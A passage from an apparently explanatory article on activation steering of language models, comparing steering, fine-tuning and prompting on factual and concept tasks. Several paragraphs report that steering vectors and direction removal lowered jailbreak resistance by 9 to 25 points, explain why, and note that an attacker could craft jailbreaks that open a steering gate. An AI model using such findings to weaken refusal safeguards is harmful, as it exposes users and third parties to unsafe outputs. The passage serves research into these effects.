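| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 88–94 | 88 → 85–93 | 60 → 42–55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 84–100 | 95 → 87–96 | 92 → 77–84 |
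| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 72–81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44–50 |

Plain harmful requests caused few problems, but resistance to jailbreaks fell with every method in every model, even though the training examples included harmful requests paired with refusals to preserve the safeguard. Leaving those examples out gave similar results.

According to Goyal and Daumé, a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests does the same for harmful requests with a jailbreak because the two produce similar hidden states. In a two-dimensional projection of layer 20 in Qwen, the two kinds of request lay close together. The projection leaves out most of the hidden state, so they might still differ in directions it doesn't show.

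The study did not include element-wise scaling, but it did include removing a direction, which multiplies the activation's component along that direction by zero. This also reduced resistance to jailbreaks by 9 to 25 points. Multiplying instead of adding therefore does not by itself prevent this loss, although scaling a few neurons or heads could have a different effect.

A gate might help more than changing the operation. A gate that opened only for harmless requests that sound dangerous would stay closed for jailbroken requests if those look like ordinary harmless ones, so the steering would not change the model's existing resistance to them. However, an attacker could write a jailbreak that opens the gate, and Goyal and Daumé did not test gated methods.

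### Knowledge, examples and prompting

Neither method can give a model a fact that is missing from both its weights and its prompt. Scaling can strengthen a weakly stored fact but cannot create a missing one. A constant steering vector can make the word "Canberra" more likely, but it does so for every question, including those about France. The experimenter could build a separate vector for each fact, but would then have to supply both the fact and a rule for when to use the vector.

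This is probably one reason SADI scored about 20 points below full fine-tuning on the multiple-choice tasks described earlier. It can't be the only one, because trained edits come much closer to fine-tuning on some reasoning tasks, and fine-tuning also teaches a model how to use information it already stores.

Steering also helps less when the prompt already shows the model what to do. Li and colleagues found that ITI raised LLaMA-7B's combined TruthfulQA score by about 13 points with an ordinary prompt, but by only about 2 when the prompt contained worked examples. The examples had already produced most of the improvement steering could offer. A method that mainly corrects the form of an answer should lose even more of its advantage, since a few examples make that form clear.

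Prompting is a strong competitor to steering. AxBench measures how well models work a given concept into their answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. On Gemma-2 models, prompting scored about 0.9, the best trained steering vector about 0.5, and a difference-of-means vector about 0.2. Later methods, such as Jørgensen and Hansen's improved SAE steering, have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

These benchmarks provide little evidence about element-wise scaling, because AxBench did not include SADI or a similar method. The task also favours methods that can introduce something new. Goyal and Daumé point out that it rewards a model for mentioning the concept even when the concept is irrelevant to the question.

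Prompting works less well when the model has trouble following the instruction. For example, telling a model to read the middle of a document carefully does not change how its attention depends on position, but scaling the right coordinate does. Users may also try to override a prompt, since the model reads it as text. For such uses, a relevant test compares a steered model with one given the best available prompt, on the same inputs and with the same attempts to defeat each.
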